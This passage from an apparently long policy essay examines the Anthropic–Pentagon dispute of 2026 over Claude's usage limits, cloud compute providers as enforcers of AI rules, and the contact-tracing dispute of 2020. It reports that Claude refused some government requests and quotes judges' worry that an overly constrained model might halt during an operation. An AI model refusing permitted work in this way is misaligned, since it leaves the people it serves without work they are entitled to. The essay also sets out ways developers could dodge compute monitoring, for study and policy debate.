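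Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to obtain Claude without the limits. That 1950 law lets the government require companies to fill its orders first. On 26 February Amodei announced that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

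### The ban and the designations

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and added that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Read literally, this barred even a caterer on an army base from using Claude.

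Civilian agencies began to comply that evening. The Treasury and the State Department dropped Claude, and the next day the Nuclear Regulatory Commission turned down a request to use it.

The paperwork came afterwards, beginning with a four-page risk assessment that Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei, wrote on Monday 2 March. The next day Hegseth signed designations under two separate laws. On 4 March Michael, who had just called the company hostile, emailed Amodei about new contract wording and told him "we are very close here". Days later, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days.

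Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. Anthropic (2026) explained in a brief that each designation rested on a different statute. Challenges under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. The older law, known as Section 3252, has no such rule, so Anthropic challenged that designation in the district court in San Francisco, along with the orders of 27 February.

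| | Section 3252 | 2018 Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Court | District court, San Francisco | D.C. Circuit |
| Whose sabotage the law covers | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Other measures before the court | The President's order and Hegseth's ban on contractors | None |
| Early ruling | Injunction for Anthropic, 26 March | Stay denied, 8 April |
| Main ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August | For the Pentagon, 2 to 1, 25 September |

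### Lin's ruling

Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, in breach of the First Amendment. She relied heavily on officials' own words. Hegseth had attacked the company's "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric" in a post, and Michael had written in a memo that the risk had grown partly because of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

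The government replied that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused in private. Lin was not persuaded, because the two restrictions had been in place throughout the relationship. During that time the Pentagon had given Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and no official had recorded a supply chain concern until the dispute became public.

She also found that Anthropic did not fit Section 3252, which concerns covert sabotage rather than a supplier's open insistence on a contract term. Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude in the middle of an operation, but the company submitted evidence that it could not access a deployed model, and the government did not contest that evidence. The government then argued that Anthropic might tamper with a future version. That is possible in principle, although the Pentagon tests each version and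 decides whether to deploy it.

Lin set aside the Section 3252 designation and Hegseth's ban on contractors, which the government conceded had no basis in the statute. She also barred agencies from carrying out the President's order. But she rejected Anthropic's claim that the President had usurped Congress's powers, and she left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

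The D.C. Circuit had been more cautious from the start. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges refused in April to suspend the other designation because the country was in an active military conflict. They weighed the conflict against a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company".

In September, Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, the main reasons were that restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing tasks that government users requested, and that the two sides had disagreed about whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation already under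 way. Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that an overly constrained model might shut down and cause an operation to fail (quoted in Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The majority considered it the job of the President and the defence secretary to weigh that danger against others.

The majority rejected the free speech claim because it thought the department had acted over a contract term that the Pentagon considered essential. It also held that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the decision.

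Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She did not think Anthropic met the 2018 Act's definition of a supply chain risk, so in her view the Pentagon's expertise could not settle the matter. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that she had called the Pentagon's decision a "spectacular" overreach at the hearing in May.

### Why the courts disagreed

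The wording of the two laws explains part of the difference. Section 3252 requires an "adversary", which hardly describes a company with a top-secret clearance. The 2018 Act covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or otherwise manipulate a product, so the Pentagon did not have to show that Anthropic was an adversary. But restrictions that a supplier has openly declared count as manipulation only under a broad reading of the Act.

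The judges also took different views of the same incidents. In 2025, Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial model instead of Claude Gov, and Anthropic helped to fix the problem. An Anthropic executive had also asked a contractor about the overseas operation, and Amodei later confirmed that the company had no objection. Lin saw both incidents as misunderstandings that had been cleared up, while the majority in Washington saw them as signs of what might happen in a war. Rao told the May hearing that the technology was "a fundamental black box", which is true, but the government conceded before Lin that this is equally true of other companies' models.

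The ultimatum of 24 February supports the majority's view of the motive. Hegseth tied the penalty to the contract clause, so he would presumably have dropped it if Anthropic had signed. Lin's account better explains how far the penalties went, since a disagreement about military contracts gives the Treasury no reason to stop using Claude. The D.C. Circuit did not have to explain the Treasury's decision, because it was reviewing only the exclusion from the Pentagon's own supply chain.

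The two rulings are compatible. The Pentagon may bar Claude from its systems and from its contractors' work for it, while civilian agencies may use Claude and defence contractors may use it in work for other customers.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the petition argues that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility. It also says that Hegseth skipped the advance notice Congress required, citing urgency in a single sentence, and that the majority excused this as a harmless error. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree to a rehearing. Morse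 notes that the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018, which is suggestive but a small sample.

### The best case for each side

Unlike a software company, an elected government answers to voters, Congress and the courts for how it fights. Amodei acknowledged on 26 February that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. But somebody has to interpret a limit on lethal autonomous warfare. If a dozen fast boats approach a warship at night, and the commander wants software to choose targets because the crew cannot keep up, somebody has to decide whether the limit applies.

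Michael told Lin's court that Anthropic's leaders had said at a meeting in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but a commander under attack cannot wait for a supplier's approval. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, Thayer (2026) argues more broadly in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a company may decline the government's business, but an essential supplier creates too much uncertainty if it reserves control over lawful military uses.

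Anthropic's best argument is that it knows how its models fail. A manufacturer that expects its product to kill the wrong people should be free not to sell it for that purpose, even if the purpose is legal. Anthropic had not tried to stop any particular operation, and Amodei offered more than once to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Military opinion was not united behind Hegseth either, as former defence secretary Leon Panetta and a group of retired senior officers supported the company in the D.C. Circuit.

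These positions are easier to reconcile than the insults suggest. The Pentagon can insist on "all lawful uses", Anthropic can decline, and the Pentagon can buy from someone else. The government argued that this was not enough because Claude might return inside a subcontractor's product. That problem is real, but Lin thought ordinary procurement rules could deal with it, and the Pentagon gave no reason in its records why they could not.

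Anthropic's position depends on the Pentagon being able to buy from someone else. If every capable supplier had kept the same two bans, the companies together would have imposed a limit on the American military that Congress had not imposed.

### The rivals' terms

Other suppliers were available. Elon Musk's xAI had agreed to "all lawful use" on classified systems before the deadline, and OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of the ban.

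OpenAI's terms allowed all lawful purposes but ruled out domestic mass surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons, largely by referring to existing law and Pentagon policy. After public criticism, the company added an explicit ban on intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. It would also keep its models in the cloud, where it could run its own safeguards. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei dismissed these safeguards as "safety theater". In April, Google reportedly accepted a contract that allowed any lawful government purpose and discouraged the same two uses, but gave Google no veto.

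The written terms the Pentagon gave OpenAI were fairly close to those it had refused Anthropic. But OpenAI's original limits mostly restated what the law and military policy already required, while Anthropic's would have applied even to uses the law allowed. That difference matters in principle, but it may have mattered less in practice than Anthropic's public argument with the Pentagon.

### What it cost the Pentagon to leave

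The Pentagon had completed about two-thirds of the transition by June, and the 180-day period ended at the start of September. On 10 September, the Pentagon's technology chief said that 90% of the classified AI workload had moved (Constantin, 2026, *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*). The rest was due to follow by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). On that schedule, the transition would take about seven months, roughly a month longer than ordered but still quick for replacing a supplier embedded in classified systems.

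These figures measure time, and the loss of performance is harder to judge. The government clearly still valued Anthropic's models. In April, weeks after the designation, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its new Mythos model, and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, was starting to use it, according to press reports cited by Lin. On 29 September, four days after losing in the D.C. Circuit, Anthropic signed the White House accord on AI safety alongside its rivals.

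The dispute also burdened contractors. Trade associations told Lin's court that their members had to re-engineer products that contained Claude. One Anthropic partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a competing model for its Food and Drug Administration work, which is unrelated to defence.

### Why this was not an override

The Pentagon acted lawfully when it chose to buy AI without supplier restrictions, even if some future use of that AI might be illegal. Anthropic was also applying a general rule, because its two bans rested on its published principles and did not depend on who held office. These facts meet two of the five conditions for de facto regulation.

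It is doubtful that Anthropic controlled how the Pentagon used Claude Gov. The company could refuse to sign a contract or to supply a new version, and it could train the model to refuse some requests. But once Claude Gov was running on classified systems, Anthropic could not stop the Pentagon from ignoring the contract. Apple had much more control over Bluetooth on British iPhones than Anthropic had over Claude Gov.

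The other two conditions are not met. The Pentagon had substitutes at a tolerable cost, and it did not change its policy. Lin's account does not show that the Pentagon gave up any surveillance programme or weapon because of Anthropic's bans during the years it accepted them.

The bargaining model helps explain why the Pentagon left even though it liked Claude so much. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an unrestricted AI model is worth 100 to the Pentagon, Claude with its two limits is worth 95, and the Pentagon would lose 20 by leaving. In a single dispute, it should accept the limits, because 95 is more than the 80 it would have left after switching (100 − 20). But if giving way to Anthropic encouraged four other suppliers to demand the same limits, and the Pentagon lost another 5 for each, it would lose 25 in total by accepting, which is more than the 20 it would lose by leaving.

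Hegseth also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic, though Lawfare reported that the administration had apparently dropped the idea by 27 February. It is unclear whether the Act can force a company to sell a product on terms it has never offered. As Lin observed, using the Act would also have meant treating Anthropic as essential to national security, when the designation treated it as a threat.

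The model does not explain the designation, because punishing Anthropic gained the Pentagon nothing in this dispute once it had decided to leave. Punishment makes sense if it changes how other suppliers behave, and Lin concluded that the intended audience was probably other AI companies and defence contractors.

The potential penalty was large enough for other suppliers to notice. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, at least ten times the agreement's maximum value of $200 million. The company made that estimate for a lawsuit, and Lin's injunction prevented much of the loss. It is hard to say whether the threat influenced other suppliers. Google agreed to terms after the designation, but xAI did so before it, so at least one supplier did not need the warning.

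In 2020 the British government had no alternative to the iPhone and no penalty that Apple feared, and Apple suffered no visible harm for refusing it. The Pentagon had several suppliers to choose from and powers that could damage a company far beyond its military sales. Few other governments could put the same pressure on a company. A European defence ministry could drop Claude just as easily, but its ban would not frighten Anthropic's American customers.

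### Procurement rules after the dispute

Hegseth's January order remains the most important rule because it makes "any lawful use" the Pentagon's standard contract term for AI. The chief information officer's March memo added the ban on Anthropic's products to all current and future contracts with the defence industry.

The D.C. Circuit's decision may affect companies that have never sold AI to the military. The trade association CCIA argues in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what counts as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of their position. CCIA's members sell to the government, so they have an interest in narrow rules, but their worry follows fairly directly from the judgment. If a disagreement over contract terms can support a designation, a cloud company has to consider the possibility of being designated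 before insisting on its own usage policy.

Civilian agencies may get a similar clause. In March 2026 the General Services Administration published draft terms that would let agencies use AI systems for any lawful government purpose and would forbid those systems from refusing requests because of the supplier's own discretionary policies. The draft was not binding, but it went further than the clause Anthropic had rejected, because it covered the model's behaviour as well as the contract. If the terms were adopted, a refusal like the one the CDC encountered in 2025 could put the supplier in breach.

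## Cloud companies as enforcers of AI rules

*Compute providers* rent out the chips and data centres used to train and run AI models. They can stop a customer from training or running any model on their chips, including one the customer built itself, whereas an AI company can withhold only its own models. Researchers have therefore proposed that governments use compute providers to check that AI developers obey the law.

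A government that wants developers to report their most powerful models has to rely mostly on what the developers choose to disclose. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) suggests that cloud companies could also notice unreported models. Training such a model takes tens of thousands of chips in one place. Few companies have that many, and those that rent them out must record who used them for billing. Airlines and banks already do similar work for governments by checking passengers' identities and reporting suspicious payments.

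### Four jobs for a compute provider

Heim and colleagues describe four roles: securer, record keeper, verifier and enforcer. Take an invented start-up that rents 30,000 chips to train a model.

As a securer, the provider protects the model from theft by guarding the building, updating the machines' basic software and keeping customers' data separate. Heim and colleagues think this will stop most opportunistic thieves if the start-up is careful too, but almost certainly won't stop a state-backed hacking group. They want stricter standards for data centres that can train the most advanced models.

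As a record keeper, a cloud provider would store a start-up's name, what it rented and when. If a model trained on the provider's computers later caused harm, investigators could use these records to find out who trained it. Most of the records would stay with the provider until the government had legal grounds to request them.

A verifier compares the records with what the start-up has told the government. If the start-up reported several small models but ran all its chips together on one job for three months, the provider would ask it to explain.

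Finally, an enforcer can withhold the chips until the start-up proves that it has notified the government, slow the work down, or cut the customer off. Providers can already do this to a whole account, but normally not to a single model, because they cannot see which model a customer is running. A customer with one forbidden model could therefore lose the use of its harmless models too.

Heim and colleagues mainly want providers to enforce laws, but they also suggest that providers write safety conditions for AI development into their terms of service and enforce them without waiting for legislation. Those conditions would be the providers' own rules, like Apple's limit on Bluetooth.

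### Knowing the customer

A year earlier, *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) had worked out one part of this in more detail. *Know-your-customer* rules require a company to verify who its customers are and keep records of it, as banks do to prevent money laundering. Microsoft, which would have to do the same for its cloud customers, had already called for such a scheme.

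The scheme would apply only to customers who used at least as much computing power as it took to train the leading models of 2023, such as OpenAI's GPT-4. The provider would collect the customer's registration documents and the names of its directors and ultimate owners, and ask what the computing power was for. It would report high-risk customers to the US Commerce Department. Warning signs include unclear funding, large data flows to a country of concern, and being on the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive certain American technology. The provider would also confirm that the customer was a legal entity and not an AI system renting chips for itself.

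Egan and Heim preferred this to tighter limits on chip sales because a provider can end access at any time, but nobody can recall a chip once it ships. For the same reason, they opposed a blanket ban on Chinese use of American chips through the cloud, which a bill in Congress had proposed in July 2023. They expected a ban to push Chinese customers towards suppliers that the United States could not monitor.

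The history of banking suggests some caution. American banks largely ignored their duty to report large cash transactions from 1972 until 1985, when regulators fined the Bank of Boston $500,000. Customers then began splitting payments to stay under the $10,000 reporting limit. By 2022 financial institutions worldwide were spending an estimated $274 billion a year on compliance with financial crime rules. Egan and Heim expected checks on computing power to cost far less, because only a handful of customers would cross the threshold. That expectation was reasonable in 2023, but whether it holds depends on where the threshold is set.

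### What a provider can learn from the bill

A provider can discover a good deal without reading a customer's code:

| What the provider can see | What it reveals | Can the customer disguise it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number and type of chips, and hours of use | The most computing the customer could have done | Hardly, because the bill depends on it |
| Power use and traffic between machines | Whether the chips are working on one job | Yes, but probably at the cost of speed |
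| How busy each chip is | Roughly how much computing the customer did | Yes, but probably at the cost of speed |
| Code and data | What the model is for | The provider does not normally look |

Training a large model produces a recognisable pattern of computer use. Tens of thousands of chips run steadily for weeks, exchanging data with one another but sending little elsewhere. By contrast, an assistant that answers patients' questions would be busier by day than at night and would constantly exchange data over the internet.

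Software can learn to recognise such patterns. Heim and colleagues cite an experiment in which a classifier distinguished AI jobs across ten types of model with 95% accuracy. But researchers had run most of the test jobs themselves on a few kinds of machine, and real customers are less predictable. Even with 95% accuracy, a provider that checked 1,000 large jobs, of which ten were unreported training runs, would catch nine or ten of them but also wrongly flag about 50 of the other jobs (990 × 5%). Heim and colleagues therefore want providers to question customers when results are doubtful.

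None of this reveals a model's purpose. A model that reads hospital scans and one that designs toxins could produce the same bill.

### Counting to 10²⁶

In October 2023 President Joe Biden signed an order that required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, where one addition or multiplication counts as one operation. Nvidia's H100 chip performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training, or 40% of its rated peak, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. Reaching the threshold therefore takes:

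- 10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ seconds of work by one chip
- 2.5 × 10¹¹ ÷ 86,400 seconds a day ≈ 2.9 million chip-days
- 2.9 million ÷ 100 days = 29,000 chips for 100 days

At an assumed rent of $2 per chip per hour, that would cost about $139 million.

Heim and colleagues give a much higher figure of around 60,000 H100s for 90 days, or 5.4 million chip-days. Their estimate looks too high, because they assume that the chips run at 34% of their peak speed, which for the fastest H100 would give only about 3.4 million chip-days. The disagreement illustrates a practical difficulty for providers, who know exactly how long a customer had the chips but have to measure or estimate what fraction of peak speed they reached. A customer near the threshold could therefore fall on either side of it.

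Newer chips need less time. Nvidia rates its B200 at about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations a second for the same kind of arithmetic. At 40% of that speed, 10²⁶ operations take about 1.3 million chip-days, the equivalent of 13,000 chips running for 100 days. Training with less precise numbers could roughly halve the chip-days again.

Biden's threshold of 10²⁶ operations was meant to exempt the models of 2023 and cover the next generation. It is now small compared with the world's computing power, which Epoch AI estimates is equal to about 20 million H100s. At that level, all the chips together could perform 10²⁶ operations in three and a half hours.

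Egan and Heim recommend that providers set warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold. A customer with 29,000 H100s would trigger them on days 50 and 80. But a customer who split the work equally between three providers would reach only 33% at each and trigger no warning.

Heim and colleagues answer that providers should also watch how fast a customer is computing. A developer that trained with three providers in turn, for 33 days each, would still need 29,000 chips from each one, and any sales team would notice an order that large. Using all three at once is harder to detect, but it is also more difficult because the chips need very fast connections to one another. Providers could compare their customer lists, although American competition law may limit what they can share.

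A customer's bill can also overstate the computing power used to train a model. Egan and Heim note that developers run many trials, so a whole project may use two to four times as much computing power as the final training run. A customer billed for 10²⁶ operations may have used only a quarter to half of them for the final training run.

### What became law

The United States started to build such a scheme, then withdrew much of its legal basis. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers and report any who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. According to *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025), each report would have included the customer's name, address, means of payment and IP addresses.

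The proposal rested on two presidential orders. Donald Trump revoked one, Biden's 2023 order, on his first day back in office in January 2025. He had signed the other in January 2021, and it concerned identity checks, not AI training. Lu still described the rule as a draft in autumn 2025.

The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in its last days, also failed. It would have sorted countries into tiers for access to advanced chips and controlled the export of some models' parameters. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and formally withdrew most of it on 19 November 2026.

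The document that withdrew it also created a new control on cloud access. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, had held since 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not buy an advanced chip could therefore rent one in another country. BIS (2026) said the new rule should stop companies from getting around export restrictions this way.

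Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to certain foreign companies. These companies have their headquarters, or a parent company, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Data centres that already serve them have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". The rule is in force, but BIS is taking comments until 19 January.

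"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s or 330 B200s. At the training speed used above, 760 H100s would need more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations. The rule therefore covers customers far too small to train a leading model, and it applies according to where their owners are based, regardless of what they build.

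Congress has considered a milder approach. IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026) describes the Cloud Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced in June. The bill would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department. A reporting duty proposed in 2024 would have made such a bill less necessary, but it never took effect.

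The EU's AI Act uses a lower threshold of 10²⁵ operations, which 2,900 H100s would take 100 days to perform. The Act presumes that a model above this threshold poses a "systemic risk". The resulting duties fall on the company that offers the model, and the Act does not require the cloud company that rented out the chips to check that company's figures. The EU does make larger data centres report their energy use and data traffic, as Heim and colleagues note, but for environmental reasons.

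### Could the pattern of 2020 recur?

A public research institute in Brazil that wants to train a language model for the country's schools and courts might rent chips from an American cloud company.

If Brazil's own law required developers to notify a regulator before a large training run, and required cloud companies to check that they had, the company might withhold the chips because the institute had forgotten to notify the regulator. The company would then be enforcing a delegated rule as an agent of the Brazilian state.

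A foreign rule would work differently. Under the 2024 American proposal, the cloud company might have had to report the institute's training run to the US government. This would not have been an override, because the institute would have kept its chips. But the US government would have learned when Brazil was training a large model and how it was paying, an example of Farrell and Newman's panopticon effect.

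The November 2026 rule could affect Brazil more directly. According to Morrison Foerster, it also requires licences for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, because BIS fears that buyers there will pass them on. Companies headquartered in the United States can qualify for an exemption. A Brazilian state data centre would therefore need a US licence for its chips, while an American cloud company might not need one for a data centre in the same city. This makes it harder for the institute to leave an American cloud, because building its own data centre is one of the main alternatives. If Brazil abandoned a planned public data centre for this reason, that would be an override by a foreign rule.

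The closest parallel to 2020 would be a rule that the cloud company sets itself. Suppose it follows Heim and colleagues' suggestion and bans large training runs unless an outside laboratory has approved the developer's safety plan. Brazilian law doesn't require this approval, which takes three months to get. The institute's planned training run is lawful, but the company controls the chips and applies the rule to every customer. Whether the rule amounts to de facto regulation then depends on what alternatives the institute has and what it does.

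The institute has more alternatives than the British health service had. It can try another cloud, or build a data centre if it can get the chips. But a few companies own most of the world's AI computing power, and customers usually have to negotiate large orders in advance. If the institute's cloud provider suspended it on day 80 of a 100-day run on 29,000 H100s, about 580,000 chip-days of work would remain. A smaller cloud with 5,000 H100s to spare would need 116 days to finish, even if the institute could take its partly trained model with it. Waiting three months for the safety approval would be quicker, so the institute would probably accept the rule.

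Still, a three-month delay to a language model does much less harm than the same delay to a contact-tracing app in an epidemic. A government that objected to the rule would have time to pass a law against it. There is also no well-known case of a cloud company using such a rule to stop a government's training run, so the danger remains hypothetical.

### Providers with a stake in the outcome

Several compute providers are part of the AI industry they would have to police. Google trains its own Gemini models. By 2024, as Heim and colleagues point out, Microsoft was a close partner of OpenAI, and both Amazon and Google had ties with Anthropic. The US Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into such partnerships in January 2024.

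A provider may protect a developer it has invested in. Both gain from fast progress, which Heim and colleagues think creates "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting". They propose outside inspections, a whistleblower scheme and, if necessary, limits on the partnerships. Investment does not always prevent reporting. Amazon had invested in Anthropic, yet its researchers produced the report that led the US government to restrict two Anthropic models in June 2026. However, the researchers had tested a finished model, which is easier to report on than an undeclared training run in Amazon's own data centres.

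The opposite risk is that a provider uses safety rules against a competitor. A cloud company can see when a customer starts a large training run and how many chips it uses. If Google Cloud delayed the Brazilian institute's model for a safety review, the institute might reasonably wonder whether Google was doing so because it wanted to sell Gemini to Brazil's schools, and would have no way to find out. A public rule with a fixed threshold would give the provider less discretion and let the institute prove that it had complied.

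### Three ways around the checks

A company that owns its chips has no outside provider to monitor it. Egan and Heim suggest that the scheme might cover such companies too, but then the developer would be reporting on itself, which the proposal was meant to avoid. Biden's order partly addressed this by requiring owners to declare any computing cluster capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second, or about 100,000 H100s at full speed. Heim and colleagues also favour a register of who buys advanced chips, so that the government could compare a developer's declarations with its purchases. Self-reporting is a problem for Google and Meta, but less so for the many leading developers that rent their chips.

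A developer that dislikes American checks can rent chips from a foreign cloud company. Egan and Heim want the United States to agree common rules with its partners, and Heim and colleagues discuss a "club" of countries that would receive advanced chips only if they applied the checks. The November rule uses the same leverage without a club, because it applies to American chips in data centres anywhere. It has much less effect on chips that China designs and makes itself, and every new restriction gives foreign customers another reason to buy those chips.

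Developers keep finding ways to get the same results with less computing power. If efficiency tripled every year, a model that needed 10²⁶ operations would need about 1.1 × 10²⁵ two years later, which 1,400 B200s could perform in 100 days. A fixed threshold would miss that model. Lowering the threshold to catch it would bring in many more companies and universities, and push costs closer to those of the banks.

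Egan and Heim propose that the government regularly review the threshold. They concede that some small models already raise concerns about chemical and biological weapons, which they would leave to other safeguards. Their scheme can give early warning when someone first builds a model with dangerous abilities, since that usually takes the most computing power. It is much less able to stop others from copying the model cheaply a few years later.

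### Confidentiality and the US Constitution

Regulators would learn much more if cloud companies read their customers' code and data. Heim and colleagues consider such access unacceptable, and the large cloud companies promise not to read this material without permission or a legal obligation. Customers can also encrypt their work so that the provider cannot read it. One possible compromise is *confidential computing*, in which a sealed part of the chip confirms a fact, such as whether the developer ran a required safety test, and reveals nothing else. As of 2024, nobody had fully tested this method for checking AI models in ordinary commercial use.

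Lu examines what the US Constitution would allow. The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches by the government but does not restrict private companies. A company that searches its customers' files mainly to help the government may count as the government's agent, in which case the Amendment applies. Courts have usually let technology companies scan for images of child abuse, partly because the companies had their own business reasons for scanning.

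Billing data has little protection because the customer has already given it to the company. The Supreme Court used the same reasoning in 1979 when it refused to protect a list of dialled phone numbers. Lu thinks encrypted files deserve more protection because the customer has taken steps to keep even the provider out. The courts have not settled this, and the legal scholar Orin Kerr has argued that encryption creates no right to this extra protection.

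The First Amendment also limits what a government can make companies say. A duty to report how many chips a customer used would probably survive, because it concerns plain facts. The 2024 proposal also covered models with "capabilities that could be used" in cyberattacks. Judging whether a model has such capabilities requires an opinion, which courts are less willing to compel. Lu also argues that forcing a provider to write software that breaks its own encryption would be compelled speech. Apple made this argument in 2016, when the FBI wanted help unlocking a gunman's iPhone, but the FBI got into the phone by other means before a court settled the question.

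Lu concludes that governments should ask only for objective usage data, though she acknowledges that the things that are easiest to count may not be the ones that make a model dangerous.

Under her analysis, a cloud company that inspects customers' work to enforce its own terms has a better constitutional defence than one that does so because Congress ordered it to. An American administration that wanted closer monitoring would therefore have a reason to ask the companies to write the rule themselves. But a court that learned of the request could still treat the companies as government agents.

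A foreign public body would have even less protection, because American courts have generally not extended the Fourth Amendment to foreigners outside the United States. The Brazilian institute would have to rely on its contract, its own encryption and Brazilian law.

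## Whether a company may justifiably overrule a government

Apple and Google may have chosen the better design for contact-tracing apps in 2020, but it may still have been wrong for them to make that choice, because being right about a policy does not give a company the authority to decide it.

Many writers on these disputes treat the two questions separately. *Contact tracing apps* asks whether something could still be wrong with an app that works and protects privacy. *Surveillance-capitalist biopolitics* accepts that people can be content with Germany's decentralised app and still object that two companies dictated its rules. Tech Policy Press' *Anthropic's Red Lines Are No Substitute for Public Law* supports both limits that Anthropic put to the Pentagon, but argues that elected representatives should set them.

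### Was matching on phones the better design?

White and van Basshuysen (2021), in *Privacy versus Public Health?*, argue that a centralised app might have been ethically better. Test results took time, so warnings would have gone out sooner if users could report symptoms immediately. In one model they cite, a delay of even half a day could decide whether tracing controlled the epidemic. But many people with a cough do not have Covid. A central server, unlike a decentralised app, can follow a user's contacts over time. If few of them fall ill after the user reports symptoms, the server can treat the report as a probable mistake and release the contacts from quarantine early.

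White and van Basshuysen compare the privacy risks by multiplying the probability of each kind of breach by its severity. This method is sound, but nobody knows the probabilities. In a survey they cite, people worried less about a breach of a central server than about a skilled neighbour identifying patients, which is the weakness of decentralised apps.

Techdirt's *The Case For Contact Tracing Apps* defends Apple and Google's design, but part of its reasoning supports a centralised one. It uses the US Environmental Protection Agency's figure of about $9.5 million for each life saved and puts the value of privacy far lower. If a centralised British app had saved 100 more lives, the benefit would have been $950 million, or about $45 for each of the second app's 21 million downloads. Users who valued the extra privacy at less than $45 should then have preferred the centralised app, though it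 is unknown whether it would have saved those lives.

The companies' choice was therefore reasonable but not clearly right. Anyone who thinks they were entitled to make it needs a different argument.

### Sharon's argument from separate spheres

*Blind-sided by privacy?* (Sharon, 2020) applies the American philosopher Michael Walzer's *Spheres of Justice* (1983) to the exposure notification system. Walzer divided social life into spheres, each with its own fair way of distributing what people want. *Sphere transgressions* (Stevens, Kraaijeveld and Sharon, 2024) explains that medical care should go to those who need it, while political power should depend on equal citizenship and the ability to persuade. Walzer called it tyranny to use an advantage in one sphere to gain an advantage in another. A rich man may own a better car than his neighbours, but his money should not get him a kidney before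 them.

Sharon's argument has four premises:

1. Apple and Google earned their advantage in digital goods legitimately.
2. An advantage in one sphere should not become authority in another.
3. The design of contact tracing belongs to health and politics.
4. Apple and Google used their advantage to decide that design.

It follows that they overstepped.

**Premise 1.** Stevens and colleagues concede that technology companies also grew through unlawful data practices and by buying up rivals. An unfair advantage gives the companies even less claim to authority. A more difficult objection is that digital technology may run through every other sphere rather than form one of its own. They leave that question open and defend the idea of a digital sphere as a useful way to notice risks. The argument probably does not need that idea, because skill at making phones does not qualify anyone to set health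 policy, whether or not phone-making is a sphere.

**Premise 2** is too strong as an absolute rule. Epidemiologists strongly influenced whether schools opened in 2020, and few people would call that tyranny, because ministers could reject their advice. Sharon accepts that spheres overlap, certainly during a pandemic. According to *Peptalk summary big tech* (2022), from the University of Amsterdam's Institute for Advanced Study, she regards a transgression as at least a "red flag" that deserves investigation. That makes the premise a presumption that a good enough reason could overcome.

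**Premise 3** is only partly true, because deciding what a health authority may know is not an engineering question, even though stopping Bluetooth from draining a battery is. Sharon adds that human contact tracers judge which meetings matter, persuade people to isolate, and check that they have food and childcare for 14 days. Trappenburg (2025), in *Defending the Medical Sphere*, likewise argues that a sphere contains professional norms as well as rules about who gets what. But a centralised app would not have arranged childcare either, so the loss of the tracers' skills is an objection to apps in general and does not show that the companies chose the wrong one.

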